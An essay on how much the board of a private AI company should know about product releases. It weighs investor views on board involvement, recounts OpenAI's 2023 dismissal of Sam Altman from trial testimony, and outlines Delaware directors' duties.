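# How much should a private AI company's board know about product launches?

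## Boards, executives and the decision to release an AI product

A board of directors has legal authority over a company, and it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other executives (management) run the business day to day, which includes hiring staff, building products, setting prices and picking launch dates. In most companies nobody gives much thought to whether the directors hear about a new product before customers do. The question matters more for AI companies, partly because a chatbot can reach millions of people within days of its release, and partly because the companies that build the most capable systems warn that those systems could do serious harm.

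Some people conclude that directors should hear about such a release in advance, or even that it should require their approval. Others reply that launches are management's responsibility and that companies do worse when boards get involved. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because a board can be told about a launch without taking part in the decision.

### What a board does and who sits on it

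The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* that boards should guide strategy, monitor management, oversee how the company manages risk, and answer to the company and its shareholders. A product launch can involve any of these duties or none, so such general principles do little to settle how much a board should know about launches.

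Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who later became a venture capitalist, draws a sharper line in an essay for his firm, Greylock. He argues that the board should oversee a company's managers but not manage the company itself, largely because directors have too little time. The founders and executives of a young company work 80 to 100 hours a week, while its directors spend one or two hours on it, so directors rarely know enough to take over a decision. Hoffman does want executives to bring large commitments to the board before making them. An office lease, for example, sounds trivial but can exceed all the cash a start-up has. By that reasoning, executives should bring a decision to the board when the company could lose a lot by it, even if the decision looks operational.

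In *The Board Of Directors*, a March 2012 post on the blog AVC, Fred Wilson, another venture capitalist, lists the decisions that need a board's approval: selling the company, hiring or firing a chief executive, making a major acquisition and raising a major round of money. Product launches are not on the list. Wilson also wants the board "engaged, involved, and supportive" on matters of major strategic importance. Some launches surely qualify, but he does not explain how to tell which.

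On a private company's board, founders usually hold some seats and investors hold others, since investors often require a seat as a condition of investing. Many boards add independent directors, who are neither executives nor financially tied to the company in a way that could sway their judgment. In *The Silent Killer of Startups*, an episode of the podcast KP Unpacked, the host and start-up investor KP Reddy describes co-founders who each phone him privately to suggest that the other should leave the board. He also sits on a board where one investor's seat has passed to a fourth person, and someone has to keep explaining what the company does. An email about a forthcoming launch would notify a director who is still learning what the company does, but it would achieve very little.

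OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an unusual structure. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is the parent of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns). Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both. The chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY joined both boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

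### Private and listed companies

A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them. In return, the company has to publish its accounts and main risks and announce important news promptly. A private company sells shares to investors it has picked and tells them what their contracts entitle them to know, while the public mostly learns what the company chooses to release.

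Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a public company on 19 November 2026. Its filings for the listing disclosed information that a private company can keep to itself and its backers. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that the filings showed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and nearly $900 billion of computing commitments. They also included a warning that Anthropic's models could develop capabilities faster than the company could evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

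Wilson describes the same difference from his time on the board of a listed company. Management reported accounting problems at a business the company had recently bought, and the errors had already affected several published quarterly statements. Wilson and the other directors who were large shareholders knew that the share price would collapse, but they still had to disclose the problems immediately. If the company had been private, the bad news would have gone to its investors and perhaps its lenders.

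Listed and private companies also differ in who can hold the board to account. A listed company has many shareholders, who can vote on directors or sell at a public price, and analysts and reporters read its filings. In a private company, few shareholders have real power, and often they already have their own people on the board, so if the directors miss something, there may be nobody else to catch it. Listing doesn't ensure that directors know about launches, though, because disclosure rules govern what the company tells investors, and a chief executive can satisfy them while telling the directors little about next month's product.

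Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it plans to list in the first half of 2027 and is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was also private, though TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) points to a possible listing. France's Mistral was private too, and announced a €3 billion private funding round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Elon Musk's xAI is no longer a private company. It merged into the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. SpaceX listed that June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and xAI changed its name in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.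 Google and Meta develop their models inside companies that listed long ago. Anthropic has now gone public, but it was private for nearly all of its existence, so its record is still relevant to the question.

### Guidance, governance and meddling

Start-up board members often distinguish guidance from governance. Guidance is advice the chief executive is free to reject. Governance covers the board's binding acts, such as approving a budget, setting a limit, stopping a release or dismissing the chief executive.

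According to its notes, Reddy's podcast episode covers "the difference between governance and guidance", but the hosts never define either word. Reddy would rather directors spent meetings solving whatever problem the founder has. He complains about a director from a large corporation who spent 45 minutes of a meeting on administrative matters such as the minutes, and he calls a start-up's budget a "piece of fiction" that is hardly worth a formal vote. His co-host, Nick, half agrees. He thinks a board that does nothing but governance is a "huge problem", but so is a growing company that can't produce signed approvals when new investors ask for them.

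Reddy is impatient with votes, but he wants to know nearly everything. He exchanges about a hundred text messages a day, and he tells founders that if he learns anything new at a board meeting, shame on them. So at least one experienced director sees no tension between wanting a great deal of information and wanting very little formal control.

The best-known warning against too much board control is in Wilson's 2012 post. He wrote that the board's job is to make sure the right team is running the company, and that "Boards that meddle, that get too involved" hurt the company. Hoffman compares a director to someone in the passenger seat, who should almost never grab the wheel. He speaks from experience. At SocialNet, his first start-up, he was already shifting to online marketing when a couple of directors decided he had failed and gave him a harmful order to advertise on television. In LinkedIn's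 early days, a director insisted that the business would depend on advertising revenue, and Hoffman lost time defending what turned out to be the better plan.

These are a founder's recollections of disputes at very small companies in which he believes he was right. The disputes were about marketing and revenue, not whether a product was safe to release. Hoffman himself says that there is little point in managing the downside of a start-up worth nothing, and that protecting what exists becomes a priority once a company has thousands of employees. A developer seeking a valuation above a trillion dollars is well beyond the start-up stage he describes.

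The people who warn against meddling also object to passive boards. Wilson says that a great board is not a rubber stamp, and Hoffman criticizes the passive "yes-person" as harshly as the backseat driver. Passivity may be the more common fault. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes research in which 46 percent of boards worked mainly in a passive mode and 19 percent mainly in a controlling one. Only 9 percent used several modes, and those typically swung from passive to controlling, often after something had gone wrong. The textbook chapter *Creating a High-Performance Board* links meddling to directors who are highly motivated but not very capable. If that is right, weak directors may cause some of the harm that people attribute to involvement.

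### Five levels of involvement in a launch

Words like "meddling" and "engaged" describe a board's general habits, as does an older scale from the consultant David Nadler. His *Building better boards* sorts boards into five types: passive, certifying, engaged, intervening and operating. But a single board can be relaxed about prices and strict about new models, so it helps to have a scale for individual decisions.

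A hypothetical company already sells software developers access to a language model. It plans to add a free chatbot, running on the same model, to its website on a Wednesday.

| Level | The rule | The imagined chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told afterwards | Directors learn of the release once it has happened. | On Thursday the chief executive emails the directors a link and the first day's user numbers. |
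| Notice | Executives tell the board beforehand, without asking permission. | A week ahead, directors get two pages on what the chatbot does, what testers found and when it goes live. Nobody is waiting for a reply. |
| Consultation | Executives ask for the board's view beforehand and keep the decision. | On a call ten days ahead, two directors say that the testing on conversations about suicide looks thin. The chief executive thinks it over and launches on Wednesday anyway. |
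| Power to delay | The release goes ahead unless the board or its committee holds it back. | After the same call, the directors vote to hold the chatbot for three more weeks of tests. Without that vote it would have gone live. |
| Approval | The release cannot go ahead unless the board or its committee agrees. | The chatbot needs a vote. Too many directors are travelling for the meeting to be valid, and Wednesday passes without a launch, although nobody objects. |

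A board that is told about a launch afterwards, or given notice beforehand, is only being informed. Directors start to take part in the decision when they are consulted, but they can't bind anyone until they have at least the power to delay. That power and a power of approval can look alike on paper, but they have different effects when a board is too distracted or divided to act. The launch goes ahead if the board can only delay it, and is blocked if the board must approve it.

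The time required also differs a good deal. Notice takes an hour or two to write. Consultation needs more lead time because directors have to read the material before they can comment usefully; Reddy says that founders who send him papers the night before a meeting lose the benefit of his advice. Approval can take weeks. If a board votes only at quarterly meetings, a product that is ready on a random day waits six or seven weeks on average. A board can avoid that wait by meeting specially. In a comment on Wilson's post, Antone Johnson recalled a telephone board meeting at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that approved the sale of a company for $650 million, so a board could presumably also meet at short notice to decide on a chatbot.

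All five are standing arrangements, and none removes the board's underlying authority. Directors who only hear about launches afterwards can still order a halt or dismiss the chief executive, and they have legal duties under any of the arrangements. But they can't halt a release they don't know is coming. According to Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, the company's board didn't know in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

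### What counts as a launch

In the imagined case, the launch has a date and the company can undo it. Real AI releases vary in whether they have a date and whether the company can undo them, and how involved the board should be probably depends on both.

The case for telling the board early is clearest for a new model, because it may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, and the company may not yet know what they are. A new product on an existing model can also cause problems, even though the model's abilities haven't changed and some customers have been using it for months. The product changes who uses the model and how many people use it, and a test of the model alone can miss the problems that result. A rule that requires telling the board only about "new models" would not cover the imagined chatbot.

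Executives may sincerely regard a research preview as too minor to mention to the board, because the label suggests an experiment, but a preview that is open to everyone is a public release. Other previews are restricted. Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* recounts how an outside tester used GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models, through a customer preview programme. When access is staged like this, there is no single launch day, so a promise to tell the board "before launch" means little until someone defines which stage counts as the launch.

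A developer may license its model to a larger company, which builds it into its own product and chooses the release date. By the time of the launch, the developer's executives may have little say, and asking their board for permission would have no practical effect. The board has more influence earlier, when the developer signs the contract and settles what testing the partner must do and who can stop the release.

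Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, lets anyone with suitable computers download the model and run it independently. The company cannot recall those copies, whereas it can switch off a chatbot on its own website within hours, so directors who learn of a fault in the chatbot after launch can still limit the damage. If the board hears about a release of weights only afterwards, it has nothing left to decide, and a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with a permanent mistake. Mistral, which builds its business on open weights, faces this choice with each open-weight model.

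The claim to be tested is that heavy board involvement makes a company perform worse, and it could refer to any of the five levels. It is easy to believe if directors vote on every new feature, but would need much more explanation if they only get an email a week before a major release.

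## What OpenAI's board was told about releases, and the firing of Sam Altman in 2023

In the best-documented dispute about a board and AI releases, OpenAI directors say they were told too little. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its outside directors found out afterwards. A year later the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated within five days.

Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, brought against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Former directors and executives testified about who had told whom what. They were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and some had reasons to favour one side.

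### The nonprofit's board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI in a way that benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over three deals, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). The nonprofit's board kept authority over the whole organization. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors must serve the mission. Like Reid Hoffman, he wanted directors to oversee the managers but not run the company themselves, and he particularly emphasized evaluating the chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, as Piedmont Exedra reported from an earlier day in court, but his description of a board's role is largely uncontroversial.

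By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were executives: Altman; Brockman, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had been larger when ChatGPT came out, and had included Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk's companies and was a director from 2020 to 2023.

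The complaint that "the board" did not know about ChatGPT must be about the outside directors, because the other three directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were executives running the company that built it. In many companies the chair would press management for information on the outside directors' behalf, but at OpenAI the chair was part of management.

The outside directors had limited ways to find things out for themselves. When a lawyer asked how often McCauley was at OpenAI's offices, Sutskever answered "As frequently as board meetings", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but in 2021 it won the right to place up to ten of its own employees on site, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. With employees on site, Microsoft was probably better placed to notice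 a forthcoming product than the directors responsible for OpenAI's mission.

### ChatGPT

In May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner gave her fullest early account of the ChatGPT launch. She said the board had no advance word and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). In a video deposition played for the jury, she said she had seen screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Robertson, Lopatto and Field's live blog of the trial for The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

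Zilis remembered a stronger reaction, testifying that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that something so big had happened with no communication to directors. She said this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. She can't have meant the entire board literally, given who was on it. She also has close ties to Musk, the plaintiff. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) notes that she works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Toner and McCauley, who have no such ties, agree with her that nobody told the outside directors. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the firing, did not dispute that when he answered Toner in 2024.

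Press accounts of this testimony differ in some details. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Toner's complaint was about "ChatGPT-4", but she testified that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, so the board already knew about that model. The Khaleej Times article can be read as saying that directors protested while OpenAI was still preparing the launch, but they could not have objected in advance to a launch they discovered on Twitter.

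The GPT-4 demonstration shows that the outside directors had some information about OpenAI's unreleased work. OpenAI had shown them its most capable model months before the public could use it, but they did not hear in advance about a chat service built on an older model.

The difference has a reasonable explanation. Inside OpenAI, ChatGPT was a "low-key research preview", and staff expected few users. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting CEO Sam Altman* describes the launch as relatively quiet. As far as the executives knew at the time, they were adding a chat window to a model that outside software developers had been using since March 2022, and few boards would expect a call about that. By Fred Wilson's list, the Microsoft financing needed the board's approval but ChatGPT did not. The directors did get a say on the financing. Zilis testified that she voted for the 2023 contract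 under which Microsoft invested $10 billion.

Conflicts of interest gave executives another reason to be careful about sharing product plans. Hoffman had recently co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, and in October 2022 Sutskever texted colleagues that he felt betrayed by it. Zilis worked for Musk. D'Angelo's company later offered Poe, a product that runs on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. These conflicts are real reasons to leave a particular director out of a particular conversation, but they don't explain why no outside director heard anything.

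The bigger problem with the defence is that it depends on a forecast that was badly wrong. ChatGPT was an instant hit, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was soon urging Altman to release a paid version, according to the filing that Heath quotes. If executives have to report only the launches they expect to matter, directors won't hear about those that unexpectedly turn out to matter. A rule based on who can use a product would have covered ChatGPT, since it was obvious beforehand that access would widen from developers to the general public.

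Altman's silence was also more serious if the directors had told him that they wanted to hear about public releases, because he would then have ignored an instruction rather than made a judgement call that they disliked. The reported testimony mentions no such instruction in 2022, and Toner's remark about being used to it suggests that directors had put up with poor information for a while. She said on the podcast that by autumn 2023 they had been trying to improve matters.

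Even with a week's notice, the directors probably would not have stopped ChatGPT's release, because the base model was already in use and nobody expected the product to be a sensation. But they could have asked who would watch for misuse, what the company would do if far more people used it than expected, and whether anyone outside the product team had reviewed the chat version. This would have taken an hour and might not have changed the launch, but the answers would have given directors some idea of how OpenAI decided that a product was ready, which they badly wanted to know a year later.

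Toner's accusations of lying don't extend to the launch. There, she accuses Altman of withholding information.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board, an internal body separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. A test version of GPT-4 went out to users in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the safety board had reviewed it.

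McCauley agreed, when a lawyer suggested it, that Altman's failure to disclose this test was one of the incidents that led to his dismissal. Toner also testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. On their account, Microsoft should have taken the test to the Deployment Safety Board, and Altman should have told the directors once he knew it hadn't. The reported testimony does not show when Altman found out.

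Whatever the answer, this complaint is stronger than the one about ChatGPT. A release had bypassed the company's review, and directors who rely on a safety process need to know when people skip it. Nobody had to predict how popular the test would be to see that the board should be told.

Because Microsoft controlled this release, OpenAI's directors could influence it only through the contract between the two companies. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft broader rights to OpenAI's technology. A director who knew about the India test when that agreement came up for a vote could have asked for stricter terms on testing.

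### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, in November 2023, the month it fired Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She said this was untrue, as Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

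Murati is the best witness on this point because Altman was talking to her. The directors' evidence came largely from a memo by Sutskever, which had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question, and DSB stands for Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever said in his deposition that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had believed it at the time.

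Sutskever's admission shows how little checking was done, though it doesn't contradict Murati. One phone call to Kwon would have established what the legal department thought.

Accounts also differ on what Altman himself told the directors. Local News Matters reports that he told the board the model needed no safety review. McCauley, asked about his misrepresentation of the legal advice, said "we saw screenshots to that effect", which suggests the directors read it in someone else's messages. Misleading an executive about a safety review is serious either way, but if Altman also told the directors this, he was misleading the people whose job was to check on him. If he said it only to Murati, the failure was inside management and the directors caught it.

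Musk's lawyer asked Schizer about the same episode, telling him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because the question was hypothetical, his answer is not evidence that Altman did these things. But the principle is sound, because a safe outcome doesn't make the same executive's next report any more believable.

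### What directors heard about safety reviews

The remaining safety complaint is about how Altman described the safety process in general. McCauley agreed that one factor in the firing was his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Her brief answer leaves unclear how many of the three it had actually approved. Toner said more broadly on the podcast that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

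If that is accurate, it damaged oversight more than the silence about ChatGPT did. The directors found out about ChatGPT on Twitter and could then complain, but a director who hears that a review has taken place has no reason to ask further.

Altman's reply covers all these complaints. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings", that he was "not trying to deceive the board", and that he considered himself honest, as Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A misunderstanding about the safety reviews is at least possible. The procedures were new, and Toner herself described them as becoming "less slapdash" over time. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test for safety. In a process that loose, an executive might honestly take a reviewer's informal nod as approval. Murati's account, in which Altman attributed a specific opinion to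 the lawyers, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

Directors can protect themselves against both confusion and dishonesty by asking to see the Deployment Safety Board's written decision, and it is useful for them to learn if none exists.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI contributed engineering time and expertise to them. According to Toner's deposition, the directors learned by chance that Altman owned the fund. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured. He emailed the board to find out, and Altman's ownership came up in the exchange that followed.

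Altman should have told his fellow directors that he owned the fund, since he knew his own interests better than anyone. Toner said he should have done so because OpenAI's investors might be paying for benefits that went to the fund, and because he had presented himself as an independent director. In her testimony, she said first that he owned the fund and then that he had a "financial stake" in it. These can differ, because a person can legally own a fund without being entitled to its profits. The board needed to know about his ownership either way, if only to find out whether he also had a financial stake.

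A proposed energy deal is a useful comparison. OpenAI considered buying power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Zilis testified that the deal seemed to come out of nowhere and gave her a bad feeling. But the directors knew about the two men's interests, neither man voted on the deal, and Zilis could object before the board decided.

The people who fired Altman seem not to have had a single agreed list of reasons. Some accounts give the fund a large part in the firing, though it had nothing to do with launching a product. Another instalment of The Verge's live blog, by Field and Lopatto, summarises the testimony as saying that the board removed Altman primarily because he hadn't been candid about it. But the fund was not among the six incidents that a lawyer read to McCauley and that she accepted as factors. Four of the six concerned releases or safety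 reviews (ChatGPT, the India test, GPT-4 Turbo and the three enhancements). The other two were Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board and a false statement that McCauley said he had made about her.

### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

Toner has answered the defence of the ChatGPT launch by saying that no single incident led to the firing. She said on the podcast that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. McCauley gave similar testimony.

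This argument is fair but has a weakness. A pattern can be strong evidence when each part is solid. The ChatGPT complaint is solid but fairly minor, the GPT-4 Turbo complaint is serious but reached the directors second-hand, and the claims about safety approvals depend on what was said in private. Several doubtful incidents don't automatically amount to proof. But directors have to rely on the chief executive's word every month, and they may reasonably lose confidence well before they could prove a lie.

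The directors were also fighting over who would sit on the board. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after the GPT-4 demonstration. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably leave. Toner disagreed, because the directors had agreed that a director would have to leave only if closely involved with a company training competing models, and his company, Quora, only used other companies' models. Brockman then argued that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who was overseeing them more actively.

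Brockman's complaint might have had some merit. Staff can be unsure what to do when a director contacts them, especially if the director is also a customer. But a director who talks to staff gives the board a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control, and OpenAI's outside directors had few such sources.

Attempts to add new directors failed. Toner wanted an AI safety expert. She said that Altman mostly proposed people with a commercial start-up background and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. In October 2023, while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of the company's products. Altman objected. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing her. McCauley's complaint about a false statement dates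 from this dispute. She said that Altman had wrongly claimed she wanted Toner off the board.

Within weeks Sutskever was working with Toner. After discussions with Sutskever, the three outside directors asked for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

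### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call. According to Fortune (2023), their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

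Over the weekend the executives asked for a better explanation and didn't get one. Murati, whose screenshots had supplied much of the case, testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for fuller reasons. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In one meeting, the executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it could be consistent. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

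On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter asking for Altman's return, and later explained that he had feared the company would be destroyed. By late Tuesday 21 November the board had agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

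Toner acknowledged in her deposition that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, that the directors had not looked at their personnel files, and that they had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer. Nadella, who got no details of the reasons for the firing, told the court that the board had seemed like "amateur city" to him, according to Lopatto on the same live blog. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

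Toner said on the podcast that the directors told almost nobody beyond their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight them if he learned they planned to fire him. That might explain why they kept quiet before the vote, but not why they stayed quiet afterward, when Altman already knew and they needed the staff's support. They may have been protecting the executives who had confided in them. Some of the trial testimony blamed bad legal advice, though experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

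### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 and kept the full report private.

According to the summary, the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. The directors were not acting on worries about OpenAI's finances, what it had told investors and customers, how fast it was developing its technology, or whether its products were safe and secure. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. They had expected the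 firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, which means they did fire Altman because they thought he wasn't candid. The summary includes no finding on whether they were right to think so.

The finding about product safety seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, in which most of the incidents involved releases or safety reviews. They can both be true if the directors were worried about what Altman told them about safety reviews and were not claiming that a particular product was dangerous. The distinction is narrow, because directors who rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a model has passed its tests will soon doubt the tests if they doubt the chief executive's honesty.

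There are also reasons to want the full report. The directors on the committee that commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed Taylor for the board. Zilis said she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Without the full report, outsiders can't check WilmerHale's reasoning on any individual disclosure, though none of this shows that WilmerHale got anything wrong.

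Toner and McCauley made their case publicly in an Economist article in May 2024, two days before Toner's podcast, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that Altman had been forthcoming in their dealings with him. Taylor separately said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, repeated WilmerHale's finding about safety, and noted that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. These replies do not address the question Toner raised. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be open with the new directors, so how Altman treated them in 2024 is weak evidence of what he told their predecessors in 2022.

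Along with the review, the new board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, extra board committees and an anonymous hotline that lets staff and contractors report concerns without going through Altman. The published list did not include a rule about telling directors of releases, though later in 2024 OpenAI created a board committee with the power to delay releases.

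### The verdict

Musk sued for breach of charitable trust, aiding and abetting that breach, and unjust enrichment, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), an economics consultancy. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken donations meant for a charity and used them to build a business. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied in closing that nobody had shown any restrictions on Musk's donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The advisory jury sided with Altman on 18 May 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

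The 2023 firing came into the trial mostly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy. Jurors didn't have to decide whether he should have told directors about ChatGPT, whether he lied to Murati about the legal advice, or whether the directors were justified in dismissing him. They could have believed all of Toner's deposition and still rejected Musk's claims about the donations. So Altman's win doesn't settle whether the directors' accusations are true, though several people have now repeated them under oath.

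### What the case can show

OpenAI's outside directors depended mainly on Altman for information about the company. When they stopped believing him, they had no good way to check what he said, so they relied on screenshots from executives who did not want him to know. They treated this second-hand knowledge as grounds for dismissing him. In his deposition, Sutskever drew the sensible lesson that such knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

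The outside directors also had the legal power to adopt a written rule on notice of releases, ask for the Deployment Safety Board's records, or hire an investigator before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. Any of these would have been less drastic than firing the chief executive. The deadlock over new directors may have made them feel they were running out of time. Three of the board's six members were executives, so the outside directors could pass little without Sutskever or one of the other two executives, whom they distrusted. But the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman could have voted to order him to produce documents.

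The directors used their greatest power when they fired Altman, but its effect depended on people who had no vote. The staff could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. The directors needed to persuade both groups but had prepared almost nothing for doing so. A record of specific questions, answers and missed notices would have helped, and would have been easier to make public than confidential screenshots. Regular notice of releases would have routinely produced part of that record.

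OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most successful product in its history, without telling its outside directors, and the company's worst week came when they intervened. A sceptic could conclude that boards should stay out of launches. But an email to the directors would not have made ChatGPT less successful, and the four who fired Altman never tried to stop a release. They went from knowing too little to taking the most disruptive step available, much like the boards in the INSEAD research that swung from passive to controlling.

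A single case can't establish how often boards are left uninformed about releases, and OpenAI was unusual because a nonprofit controlled a business that needed billions of dollars. The case also can't establish that better information would have saved the board's relationship with Altman. If he was as unreliable as the directors believed, he might not have followed a rule requiring him to notify them of releases. A few regular emails might have been enough if the conflict was mostly a misunderstanding.

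## What the law requires directors to know

The state where a US company incorporates sets the rules for its directors, and for most US AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Delaware. Directors, not stockholders, manage the company, a basic principle of Delaware law according to the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Delaware has no rule about product launches, so what directors must know about a launch follows from a few general provisions and a line of court cases about health care, banking, ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft.

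### Authority, information and the benefit of the doubt

Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires that a corporation's business be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. This wording lets directors vote on every product launch or leave launches entirely to executives.

The same section gives boards easy ways to vote. A board can give its powers to a committee with as few as one member, meet by phone, or act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or by email. In the earlier example, the company missed the chatbot's Wednesday launch because too many directors were travelling, but a committee of two could have approved it by phone.

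Directors can't check everything themselves, so the code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. When Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved a change to GPT-4, they could normally have relied on his statement. A director who has stopped believing the person reporting can less easily claim good faith. The protection also covers only information that somebody presents, so it does little for a director who is told nothing.

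Section 220 of the code gives each director a right to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A director doesn't need the rest of the board to agree, and can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to enforce the request. Toner or McCauley could therefore have asked for the Deployment Safety Board's written decisions without winning a vote on a deadlocked board. But the right only helps a director who suspects there is something worth asking for.

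When directors do make a decision, such as when to launch a chatbot, the business judgment rule usually keeps judges from reconsidering it. Courts presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. *The Delaware Way*, the state government's guide to its corporate law, describes this as deference to directors who act "loyally and carefully".

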